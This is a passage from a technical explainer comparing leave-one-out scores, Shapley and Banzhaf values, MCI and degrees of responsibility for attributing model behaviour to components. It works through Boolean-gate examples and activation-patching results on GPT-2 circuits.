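| Shapley value | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 2 | 6 |
| LOO score | 0, 0, 1 | 6 | 18 |

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) describes semivalues as the scores that meet every Shapley condition except efficiency, and credits Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981) with the formula. Kępczyński and Skibski give the conditions more exactly. The scores must be linear and symmetric, a unit that adds the same amount to every set must receive that amount, and no score may be negative if adding units never lowers the payoff.

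The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. If the payoff is 1 when more than $k$ units are intact and 0 otherwise, a unit changes it only when it joins exactly $k$ others, so each of the $n$ units scores $p_k$. Efficiency requires these scores to add up to 1, so $p_k=1/n$. This holds for every $k$ from 0 to $n-1$, so efficiency fixes all $n$ weights, not just their overall scale.

Whether efficiency matters depends on the purpose. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider it essential for interpreting models, but people who score training data often care less about it. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* points out that the condition comes from settings where players divide something transferable, such as money, and that nobody needs to divide a model's accuracy. *Data Banzhaf* adds that tasks such as finding bad training examples use only the ranking. If only the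 ranking matters, the other three conditions give no reason to prefer Shapley values to LOO scores, so the choice must depend on how well each works. In the 2026 experiments on data selection, Shapley and Banzhaf values did better than LOO scores when combined with the selection method introduced in the same paper.

### What a score of zero implies

The null-player condition requires a null player to score zero. Someone reading a list of scores usually wants the converse, that a unit with a score of zero is a null player. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky confuse the two when they use the null-player property to justify their inference from zero attention flow. They say that a LOO score of zero would not support the same inference because LOO scores are not Shapley values, but LOO scores also have the null-player property. The inference needs the converse, which holds for the flow payoff because that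 payoff is additive.

LOO scores fail the converse when one unit can replace another, as when the model needs only one of two identical representations. The units don't have to be exact copies. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, consider a chain of variables in which $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome is $X_3$ plus noise. The payoff is how much a set of variables can reduce prediction error. Once $X_3$ is available, $X_1$ adds nothing, so its LOO score is zero. But $X_1$ helps when $X_2$ and $X_3$ are missing, so its Shapley value is positive.

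Raskutti and colleagues consider a LOO score of zero correct when the question is whether one variable can be dropped while all the others are kept. They also discuss MinShap, a variant of the Shapley value that takes the smallest marginal contribution instead of the average to recover this answer. This works if a contribution that has fallen to zero stays at zero as the set grows. A researcher can therefore rely on LOO when removing one component from a network, but not when trying to find out whether the component does anything at all.

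The Shapley value does satisfy the converse if the payoff is monotone, meaning that adding units never lowers it. Every marginal contribution is then zero or positive and has a positive weight, so the average can be zero only if every contribution is zero. The same argument works for the Banzhaf value but not for LOO, which gives zero weight to all sets but one. However, neural networks often violate monotonicity. For example, Li and colleagues improved a prediction by erasing the word "bonehead".

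### Contributions that cancel

An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose both inputs are 1 and erasing an input sets it to 0. The payoffs are then $v(1)=v(2)=1$ and $v(1,2)=0$. Restoring an input adds 1 if the other is erased and subtracts 1 if the other is intact, so each Shapley value is $(1-1)/2=0$, even though both inputs affect the output. Each LOO score is $0-1=-1$, which does reflect that effect.

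This cancellation depends on the stand-in. Suppose instead that each erased input is replaced by 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the payoff is the gate's average output. That average is ½ unless both inputs are intact. After the usual shift, the only nonzero payoff is $v(1,2)=-½$. Each input then has a LOO score of −½ and a Shapley value of −¼, so both methods detect both inputs.

With more units, contributions can cancel in many more ways. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) uses a result by Dragan (2002) that gives a basis for the payoffs where a semivalue, such as the Shapley value, is zero for every unit. For two units, these payoffs are the multiples of the exclusive-or payoff. For $n$ units, they form a space of $2^n-n-1$ dimensions, which for ten units is 1,013 of the 1,023 dimensions available to payoffs. Adding any of them to a payoff leaves every Shapley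 value unchanged. Because the Shapley value is efficient, $v(N)$ must be zero for each of them, so the only monotone one is the payoff that is always zero.

Both scores can also miss the same input. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the example of a classifier with three binary inputs, where the first is a switch. If the switch is 1, the output equals the second input, and if it is 0, the output equals the third. In the example, all three inputs are 1, so the output is 1. The payoff is the average output when the erased inputs take random values.

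Restoring the switch raises the average output from ¾ to 1 if only the second input is intact, and lowers it from ¾ to ½ if only the third is. Restoring it changes nothing when both are intact or both are erased. Its Shapley value and LOO score are therefore zero, although it is not a null player. The second and third inputs have Shapley values of ⅜ and ⅛, and LOO scores of ½ and 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva call an input relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. The switch is relevant because the first two inputs together guarantee an output of 1 and neither does so alone. They also found that an input can be irrelevant by this definition and still have a nonzero Shapley value. If the second input is 0 and the others are 1, the third input is irrelevant and its LOO score is zero, but its Shapley value is ⅛. They conclude that Shapley values are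 inadequate for explaining predictions.

That conclusion is too broad, because the problem lies in the payoff. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the misleading scores entirely to the choice of payoff and proposes a replacement. For example, the payoff can be 1 if the intact inputs guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. This payoff is monotone, because keeping more inputs intact cannot undo a guarantee, and its null players are exactly the irrelevant inputs. When all three inputs are 1, the Shapley values become ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙, so the switch no longer scores zero. The LOO scores are 0, 1 and 0, so the switch still scores zero under LOO.

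*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) avoids cancellation in a similar way. It starts from minimal sets of inputs that can change the prediction while the other inputs stay fixed, and gives each input in a set a positive share of that set's weight. An input's score is therefore zero exactly when the input is irrelevant.

Scores with such guarantees can be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva consider a class of Boolean circuits for which computing the Shapley values of the average-output payoff takes only polynomial time, but deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is zero exactly for irrelevant inputs would also decide which inputs are relevant, so it can't be done in polynomial time for these circuits unless P = NP.

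It is unclear how often cancellation hides a component of a real network. Huang and Marques-Silva searched Boolean functions of three and four variables and found that misleading scores were fairly common, but small truth tables are weak evidence about trained language models. Raskutti and colleagues, writing about Shapley values based on interventions, know of no general condition that rules out cancellation and no evidence that it is frequent in applications. Researchers who estimate Shapley values by sampling orders can check for it without running the network again, because the sample already contains the individual contributions. If these are large and of both signs, the unit is not a null player, even if they average to zero.

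## One OR one: two inputs that can each do the job

The simplest case of redundancy has two units, either of which can do the whole job. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) used such a case, the expression 1 OR 1, to argue for Shapley values in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1.

The general explanation methods that Štrumbelj and Kononenko knew of hid one input at a time and recorded how the prediction changed, an approach they call myopic. They imagine doing this to a person who knows Boolean logic. Asked for 1 OR 1, the person answers 1. If we hide the first value and ask for "something OR 1", the answer is still 1, so the first value seems irrelevant. The same is true of the second value, so we would have to conclude that neither has anything to do with the answer.

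The mistake is in the last step. Each masking correctly shows that the person can do without one value when they know the other. Whether the person can do without both depends on the joint damage $\delta(1,2)$, which neither masking measures.

Shapley values require a payoff for every set of inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat a hidden input as equally likely to be 0 or 1 and take the average output. With both inputs hidden, three of the four combinations give 1, so the average is ¾. If either input is known to be 1, the output must be 1. Subtracting the average of ¾ from 1 gives $v(1)=v(2)=v(1,2)=¼$. Each LOO score is therefore ¼ − ¼ = 0. An input adds ¼ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of ⅛.

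They derived the Shapley value from Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of this pair is ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = −¼, and they split it equally between the inputs because the interaction needs both. An earlier method of theirs had also used all subsets, but it retrained the classifier for each one. Game theory let them estimate the scores by sampling orders of the inputs, without retraining. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014) again say that the method's advantage over other general methods is that it uses all subsets and so takes redundancy into account.

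The 2010 paper's claim that the scores will reflect any effect an input has on the output is too strong. The three-input switch in the previous section affects the output but has a Shapley value of zero under the same average-output payoff. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for Boolean functions with arbitrarily many inputs, an irrelevant input can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The OR gate avoids these problems because its payoff never falls when an input joins.

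Ethayarajh and Jurafsky apply the same argument to language models. If two representations play an identical, critical role in a prediction but the model needs only one, both have a LOO score of zero, while their Shapley values are equal and nonzero. The LOO scores are also zero under a graded payoff if the second representation adds nothing once the first is present. But identical units don't always form an OR. If two attention heads write the same vector, their outputs sum to twice that vector, and if the logit rises in proportion, the pair is additive and the LOO scores and Shapley values agree.

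### AND, the opposite case

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose both are 1, and erasing an input sets it to 0. Erasing either one drops the output from 1 to 0, so each LOO score is 1. Each Shapley value is ½, because the input added second gets all the credit and each input comes second in half of the orderings.

| Gate and stand-in | $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ | $v(1,2)$ | LOO score of each | Shapley value of each |
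|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, zero | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| AND, zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| OR, random value | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | ⅛ |
| AND, random value | ¼ | ¾ | ½ | ⅜ |

With zero as the stand-in, the LOO scores add up to zero under OR and to twice the payoff under AND. With random stand-ins, hiding one input lowers the AND output less, because the hidden input is still 1 in half of the draws, but the LOO scores still add up to more than the payoff.

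The Shapley values in the first two rows are the same, although one gate needs either input and the other needs both, because a game and its dual always have the same Shapley values. Erasing inputs from the OR gate does damage only if both are erased, so the damages of the OR gate are the payoffs of the AND gate. We therefore can't tell from a Shapley value of ½ whether the other unit can replace this one or is needed alongside it, but we can tell from the LOO score. For two units, the identity that links the scores gives an interaction of $2(\phi_i-\mathrm{LOO}_i)$, which is 1 for OR and −1 for AND.

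*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) criticizes the equal split in AND-like cases. It considers a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Unless every input is known, the expected product is zero, so each input gets an equal share regardless of its size. For example, inputs of 100 and 0.01 have a product of 1, and each gets ½. Adding 1 to the second input would raise the product by 100, while adding 1 to the first would raise it by 0.01, but the Shapley values don't show this difference. The equal split is still a correct answer to a question about erasure, since replacing either input with its average makes the product zero.

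Averaging over prompts can hide both OR and AND structures. Suppose two units form an OR on half the prompts and an AND on the other half. Their average payoff is ½ when only one is intact and 1 when both are, so the average is additive. Both scores are then ½ for each unit, although the units don't contribute independently on any single prompt.

### More than two copies

Suppose there are $k$ units and any one of them is enough for a payoff of 1. A unit adds 1 if it joins the empty set and nothing if it joins any other. Its average contribution is therefore 1 for one of the $k$ possible set sizes and 0 for the rest. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) describes the Shapley value as the simple average over sizes, which here is $1/k$. The Banzhaf value is $1/2^{k-1}$, because only one of the $2^{k-1}$ sets the unit could join is empty.

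| Number of copies | LOO score | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Effect when present alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 1 |
| $k$ (at least 2) | 0 | $1/k$ | $1/2^{k-1}$ | 1 |

The LOO score falls to zero as soon as there is a second copy. The Shapley value declines more slowly, and the copies' values always add up to 1. The Banzhaf values of ten copies add up to about 2% of the payoff. If the payoff instead requires all $k$ units, each unit's Shapley and Banzhaf values stay the same, but its LOO score becomes 1 and its effect when present alone becomes 0.

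### Partial overlap

Most redundant units are not exact copies. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes an outcome identical to a variable $X_1$, and further variables that are noisy versions of $X_1$, each with a correlation of 0.5 to it. The payoff $v$ is the share of the outcome's variance that a set of variables can predict. With one noisy variable, $X_2$, the payoffs are $v(1)=1$, $v(2)=0.25$ and $v(1,2)=1$.

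The LOO scores are 0.75 and 0, and the Shapley values are 0.875 and 0.125. Each Shapley value is 0.125 higher than the matching LOO score, which is half of the 0.25 that either variable can predict.

With nine noisy variables, the overlap is much larger, because together they predict 75% of the variance. $X_1$ still predicts the outcome perfectly, but its LOO score is 0.25 and its Shapley value is about 0.48. Each noisy variable has a LOO score of zero and a Shapley value of about 0.06. Catav and colleagues note that all the Shapley values, including that of $X_1$, approach zero as the number of noisy variables grows.

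### The case for leave-one-out

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, defend a zero score for redundant variables. They study LOCO ("leave out covariates"), the version of LOO used in regression, which drops a variable, refits the model and records how much the prediction error rises. This gives the score a clear meaning, whereas it is hard to say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, or whether a variable with ten times the Shapley value of another is ten times as important. Dropping a variable that has a perfect copy does not raise the prediction error, so they call its score of zero "technically correct". They also see no reason why importance should depend on models that lack most of the variables and predict badly, or why the scores should add up to a fixed total.

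They also don't think that Shapley values solve the problem of redundancy. Suppose an outcome depends on a variable with variance 1 and coefficient $\beta$, and there are $d$ identical copies of that variable, including the original. Each copy has a LOCO score of zero and a Shapley value of $\beta^2/d$, which is also close to zero when $d$ is large. A reader who takes a small score to mean that a variable is unimportant will be wrong in both cases. But adding up the copies' Shapley values still recovers $\beta^2$, whereas their LOCO scores add up to zero.

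Their other example is a variable that doesn't affect the outcome. The outcome is $\gamma$ times the sum of the other $d-1$ variables, but all $d$ variables are identical, so this one still gets a positive Shapley value. (They give it as $\gamma^2d^2$, but efficiency requires $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$, because the $d$ variables split a total of $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$ equally.) This objection doesn't apply to erasure in a trained network. A regression payoff measures what a variable could predict, whereas an erasure payoff measures how the network uses a unit, so a unit it doesn't use is a null player.

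Unlike erasure, LOCO also refits the model, which can then learn to use another variable. The networks that Li and colleagues retrained without dimension 31 did this. When erasing a unit from a trained network does no damage, the network already works without that unit.

Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that users may misread a score of zero to mean that the outcome doesn't depend on the variable. They suggest scoring groups, starting with a single variable, repeatedly adding the variable most correlated with the group, and recording the LOCO score at each step. For the OR gate, the score is 0 for the first input and 1 for the pair, which reveals the redundancy. With ten exact copies, though, the score stays at zero until the group contains all ten.

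They also recommend dividing the LOCO score by the part of the variable's variance that the other variables cannot predict. In a linear model this gives $\beta^2$, however strong the correlation. For exact copies the result is zero divided by zero, and they think it is reasonable to say that one cannot estimate a single copy's importance from such data. Someone studying a trained network has more evidence, because they can erase one copy and leave the other intact.

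### The case for sharing the credit

The argument for Shapley values is that the two inputs of the OR gate produced an output of 1, so their scores should add up to 1. Since the inputs are interchangeable, each should get half. On this view, a unit's score describes its part in what the model did and doesn't predict what would happen without it.

Kumar and colleagues reply that people don't usually explain events by dividing them up among their causes. They cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of a beetle species that grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary.

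LOO scores match that preference. The wings would not have grown longer without the right temperature, so the temperature scores 1, and each mutation scores 0. The Shapley values are ⅔ for the temperature and ⅙ for each mutation. They also rank the temperature first, by a factor of four, so the two methods disagree only about whether the mutations should get any credit. I think they should if the scores are meant to explain the wings, because the LOO scores alone don't show that the beetle needed a mutation.

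The beetle example also shows how copying an input can lower its score. With only one mutation, the mutation and the temperature each have a Shapley value of ½. The second mutation lowers the mutations' combined share to ⅓ and raises the temperature's to ⅔. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant variable can change every score, even when the model's predictions stay the same. If a sensitive attribute has a perfectly correlated proxy, two fairness audits of the same model can give different results depending on whether they count the proxy as a separate player.

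Catav and colleagues give an example in which copying a variable reverses the ranking. The outcome is true if the first of three variables is true and at least one of the other two is. The payoff is mutual information, which measures how much a set of variables reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. With three more copies of the first variable, each of the four identical variables gets 0.15, while the other two rise to 0.18 and rank highest. A scientist who measures many proteins related to a suspected disease mechanism would therefore lower each protein's rank. The four copies together still have about 0.6, most of the credit, but the ranking misleads because it compares one copy's share with the full score of a variable that has no copies.

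One response is to give up the equal split. Il Idrissi and colleagues explain that the scores remain efficient under any weighting of the orders. If unit 1 of an OR pair comes first with probability $p$, it gets $p$ and unit 2 gets $1-p$. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to use only orders in which causes come before their effects. A variable that only copies an earlier one then gets zero and leaves the other scores unchanged. The method requires knowing which variable is the original, and Kumar and colleagues consider its sensitivity to such knowledge a significant limitation.

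### Full credit for every copy

Catav and colleagues avoid dilution by not dividing the credit. Their score, marginal contribution feature importance (MCI), is the largest marginal contribution a unit makes to any set, so every copy in an OR scores 1, however many copies there are.

MCI follows from three conditions: a unit's score must be at least its LOO score, removing other units must never raise the score, and the score must be the smallest that meets the first two conditions. To see why these conditions give the maximum, take any set $S$ and remove every unit outside it except the one we are scoring. That unit's LOO score is now its contribution to $S$, so its original score must be at least as large. This holds for every $S$, so the smallest possible score is the unit's largest contribution.

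In the mutual-information example, MCI gives 0.75 to the first variable and 0.25 to each of the others, and copying does not change these scores. But with four copies, the scores add up to 3.5, while the variables provide only about 0.95 bits of information. MCI also gives each input of an AND gate a score of 1, so, like the Shapley value, it cannot distinguish AND from OR.

MCI is meant for studying the world through data, not for studying a particular model. In an earlier version of the paper, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) contrast a scientist with an engineer. If several genes carry the same information about a disease, the scientist should consider them equally important, but the engineer wants to know which of them the model uses. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) give the example of a pair of identical variables. Lasso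 regression puts all the weight on one and ridge regression divides it equally, yet the two models make the same predictions.

A researcher studying a trained network is in the engineer's position. They can still compute MCI from erasure payoffs, and a unit that the network ignores would correctly score zero. But the proof that MCI is the only suitable score assumes that adding a unit never lowers the payoff, which is often false for networks. The maximum may also come from a set in which nearly everything else is erased, where the network's behaviour gives the least evidence about how it normally works.

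Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, list three other shortcomings of MCI. It requires training exponentially many models, underrates correlated variables that matter through interactions, and can give credit to variables unrelated to the outcome. Harel and colleagues illustrate the last problem with an example in which smoking causes cancer and leads people to chew gum, and doctors recommend gum for earache. Earache alone does not predict cancer, but a gum chewer without earache is more likely to be a smoker than one with it. Earache therefore helps to predict cancer once we know who chews gum, and MCI gives it a positive score. LOO and the Shapley value would also give it a positive score, so this problem is not a reason to prefer either of them to MCI.

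The MCI for the average payoff can differ from the average of the MCIs on individual prompts. If a pair of units forms an OR on half the prompts and an AND on the other half, each unit has an MCI of 1 on every prompt but only ½ for the average payoff. LOO scores and Shapley values don't have this problem, because both are additive. Harel and colleagues prove that MCI's conditions are incompatible in general with the requirement that a global score be the average of the local ones.

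### Degrees of responsibility

A similar problem arises with votes in research on causation. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference, yet the votes together decided the election. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. After an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

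For $k$ units that can each do the job, one has to erase the other $k-1$ before the outcome depends on the last, so the degree of responsibility is $1/k$, the same as the Shapley value. The two measures differ in other cases:

| Case | LOO score | Shapley value | MCI | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, OR | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two inputs, AND | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Each winning vote, 11–0 | 0 | 1/11 | 1 | 1/6 |
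| Each winning vote, 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |

The degree of responsibility gives redundant units some credit, as the Shapley value does, and distinguishes OR from AND, as the LOO score does. But it doesn't divide up the payoff. The eleven voters' degrees add up to almost 2, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the measure does not act like a probability.

It also applies only to outcomes that either happen or don't, so using it with a logit difference requires a threshold. The two attention heads from the first section raise the logit difference by 2 and 3 separately and by 4 together. If the outcome is a rise of at least 2, either head is enough, so each has a degree of ½. With a threshold of 3, only the second head matters, so the degrees are 0 and 1. With a threshold of 4, both heads are necessary, so both degrees are 1.

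Chockler and Halpern also discuss a case in which the two causes are not interchangeable. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. A payoff that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke is an OR, so any symmetric method gives both throws the same score. When Chockler and Halpern add variables for whose rock hits the bottle, Suzy's degree of responsibility is ½ and Billy's is 0.

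When either of two units in a network can do the job, the second may supply the same information as the first all along, or it may start only after the first is erased. Both cases can produce the same payoffs, and therefore the same leave-one-out scores and Shapley values. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure what the second unit does while the first is still intact.

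## Activation patching: testing components from both directions

A leave-one-out test starts with the intact model and disables one unit. Another test starts with everything relevant disabled and restores one unit. Researchers do both with activation patching, which replaces some activations in one run of the model with activations saved from a run on another prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that the two directions are not symmetric and can give very different results.

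### Clean and corrupted prompts

Suppose we want to know how a model completes the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The corrupted prompt is a similar sentence with a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in". We run the model on both prompts and save the activations. Noising means running the model on the clean prompt while replacing one component's activation with its activation from the corrupted run. If the preference for "Rome" over "Paris" weakens, the component was necessary for that preference. Denoising means running the model on the corrupted prompt while replacing one component's activation with its activation from the clean run. If the preference for "Rome" returns, the clean activation was sufficient to restore it.

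The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the test can detect. Both sentences ask where a landmark is, so a component that responds to this kind of question has a similar activation in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. Such a component may still matter a great deal to the answer. To find where the model represents the language of the prompt, Heimersheim and Nanda would patch in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence.

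### Components in parallel

Noising a component is resample erasure with the stand-in value taken from a chosen prompt, so its effect is the component's LOO score. In the corrupted run, every component has its stand-in value, and denoising restores the original value of one component $i$. The effect is $v(\{i\})$, that component's contribution when all the others are erased, provided that the components work in parallel (none takes another's output as input) and together carry every difference between the prompts.

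Heimersheim and Nanda give an example in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C, and only C connects to the output. Noising gives the LOO scores from the previous section, so it detects both inputs if C computes A AND B and neither if C computes A OR B. Denoising does the reverse, because restoring one input is enough for OR but not for AND.

With two parallel units, a unit's Shapley value is the mean of its denoising and noising effects, and the denoising effect minus the noising effect is the interaction $I(1,2)$. Running both tests on both units therefore determines the entire payoff.

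### Components in series

Most components of a transformer also feed later ones. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising detects both words, the head, and the neuron, while denoising detects only the neuron. Patching in the neuron's clean activation restores the answer even though the head's output is still corrupted, because that activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel".

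A unit left intact while all others are erased has no such advantage, because it computes its output from whatever still reaches it. When the head is erased, "Nobel" does not reach the neuron.

The difference is easiest to see in a chain where A feeds B, B feeds the output and the payoff of 1 requires both. The erasure payoffs are those of an AND gate, so each unit has a LOO score of 1, a payoff of 0 alone and a Shapley value of ½. Noising either unit lowers the payoff by 1, but denoising either unit restores the full payoff. If we restore B, its clean activation already reflects A's clean output. If we restore A, B computes its clean output from A's restored activation. The mean of the noising and denoising effects is therefore 1 for each unit, twice the Shapley value. For components in series, noising still gives the LOO score, but denoising no longer gives the contribution to the empty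 set.

### A majority of three

Even for parallel units, the two tests cover only the smallest and largest sets that a unit can join. With $n$ units, sets of intermediate size carry the remaining $(n-2)/n$ of the weight in the Shapley value. This share is zero for two units, one third for three, and almost 99% for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

Suppose the payoff is 1 when at least two of three units are intact and 0 otherwise. Noising one unit has no effect because the two left intact are enough for a payoff of 1, and denoising one has no effect because a single intact unit is not enough. But adding a unit to exactly one other raises the payoff from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives one-unit sets a third of the total weight, so each unit's value is ⅓.

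| Payoff for three parallel units | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Mean of the two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR (any one is enough) | 0 | 1 | ½ | ⅓ |
| AND (all three needed) | 1 | 0 | ½ | ⅓ |
| Additive (⅓ from each) | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Majority (any two are enough) | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |

Any two of the units form an OR gate when the third is intact and an AND gate when it is erased. Patching pairs reveals this structure, because noising any two units lowers the output by 1 and denoising any two raises it by 1. With 144 heads, there are 10,296 pairs to test. Even this search would miss a majority of five units, and finding one would require testing up to 487,344 triples.

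### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use noising and denoising to classify the connections within a circuit, the part of a model that carries out a particular task, into AND, OR and ADDER gates. Each gate consists of a receiver component and the senders that feed it. In an AND gate the receiver needs all its senders, in an OR gate it needs at least one, and in an ADDER gate its output is the sum of what they send. Their first corollary is that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates.

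Some search methods find part of an OR gate by noising. A greedy search removes connections one at a time and makes a removal permanent if it does little harm. In a two-sender OR gate, it removes the first connection it tests and then has to keep the second, so the search order determines which one survives. Methods that estimate each connection's effect with all others intact miss both connections.

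One of the two connections is enough for a faithful circuit, meaning one that reproduces the model's output by itself. A complete circuit needs both, because removing it should ruin the model's performance, and either connection can maintain that performance alone.

Chen and colleagues combine the two tests to recover all three kinds of gate. They label a connection AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do. They tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks: supplying the recipient's name, completing a year that must be later than an earlier one, and grammatical agreement. Removing the circuit found by the combined search did more damage than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone.

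They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of the resulting circuits. The table gives the average for noising circuits minus the average for combined circuits on the name task.

| Search method | 100 connections | 1,000 connections | 5,000 connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 3.4 | 21.8 | 127 |
| Learned mask | 8.4 | 89.6 | 509.5 |
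| Gradient estimate | 0.6 | 4.7 | 14.5 |

The difference is smallest for the gradient estimate, which fits the explanation above because that method misses the whole OR gate instead of keeping one of its inputs at random. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than those found by noising. The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the denoising circuit is too small, it omits some ADDER connections, which are then labelled AND. Chen and colleagues assume that equal sizes are best, based on a test with a noising circuit of 100 connections.

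The labels match the components' known functions. On the name task, the senders of an OR gate almost always had the same function, as one would expect if they can replace each other, while the senders of an AND gate usually had different functions.

Chen and colleagues also claim that any circuit is a combination of these three gates. The majority payoff is a counterexample under their own definition, which requires all the senders of a gate to stand in the same AND, OR or ADDER relation to the receiver. Their toy transformer needs only a small change to compute it. It has two heads that each output 1, and a function $m$ of their sum $x$ that turns them into a gate. For AND, $m(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With a third head and

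$$m(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2),$$

the output is 0, 0, 1 or 1 when 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads are intact. Two ordinary neurons can do this.

One could rewrite the majority as an OR of three ANDs, one for each pair of senders, but the three AND receivers would not correspond to any components of the model. Exclusive-or can't be rewritten this way at all, because adding a second sender lowers its output, and adding a sender never lowers the output of any combination of AND gates, OR gates and sums.

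The combined method would also misclassify the majority. If it tests each connection with the others unchanged, the connection's noising and denoising effects are both zero, so the method omits all three. If it uses greedy search, it drops the first connection it tests. The other two then act as an AND gate in the noising search, where the first is corrupted, and as an OR gate in the denoising search, where the first is clean. Each search keeps both, so the method labels them ADDER, although neither contributes independently of the other.

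### Interactions within a patching effect

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study the gap between the two effects for a single component:

$$\text{noising effect}=\text{denoising effect}+\mathrm{INT}.$$

The interaction term INT measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model runs on the clean or the corrupted prompt. It is negative if the component matters less when the rest is clean, as in an OR gate, and positive if it matters more. For two parallel units, it equals $-I(1,2)$.

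Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that INT is zero if everything after the component is linear. Otherwise its size is at most the product of three quantities: how much the change of prompt alters the component's output, how much it alters the signals that bypass the component, and how curved the later computation is. The two tests should therefore agree when the prompts are similar, as they did in GPT-2 small, where the rank correlation between noising and denoising effects across heads was 0.996 on an agreement task whose prompts differ in one word. On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when that prompt used three new, different names. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the correlation on the year task was only 0.10.

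With three new names, each test undervalued a different kind of head:

| Head in GPT-2 small | Role on the name task | Denoising effect (rank of 144) | Noising effect (rank of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) | Copies the recipient's name to the output | 2.575 (1st) | 0.294 (12th) |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect which name occurs twice | 0.020 (19th) | 1.082 (2nd) |

Head 9.9 looks minor under noising because other heads make up for most of the loss. Head 5.5 looks irrelevant under denoising because its information is useless when the rest of the model is processing a prompt without a repeated name. The top 26 heads by denoising effect include only one of the nine heads that help detect the repetition, whereas the top 26 by noising effect include all nine.

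Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the damage from erasing several components together is the sum of their noising effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more. These cross-interactions are the $I(T)$ of the first section, with the same sign. For example, on the year task they found that erasing all the neurons in layer 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, erasing all those in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, and erasing both sets lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is 0.216, so if these two layers are the only units, their Shapley values are 0.482 and 0.625.

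In a test with larger groups, erasing the 26 heads of the published circuit for the name task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but erasing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is erased. If we treat the two groups as two units, their LOO scores are 4.75 and 1.44, which add up to far more than the total effect of 3.68. Their Shapley values are about 3.50 and 0.18. The second value is small because it averages the benefit of 1.44 and the harm of 1.08.

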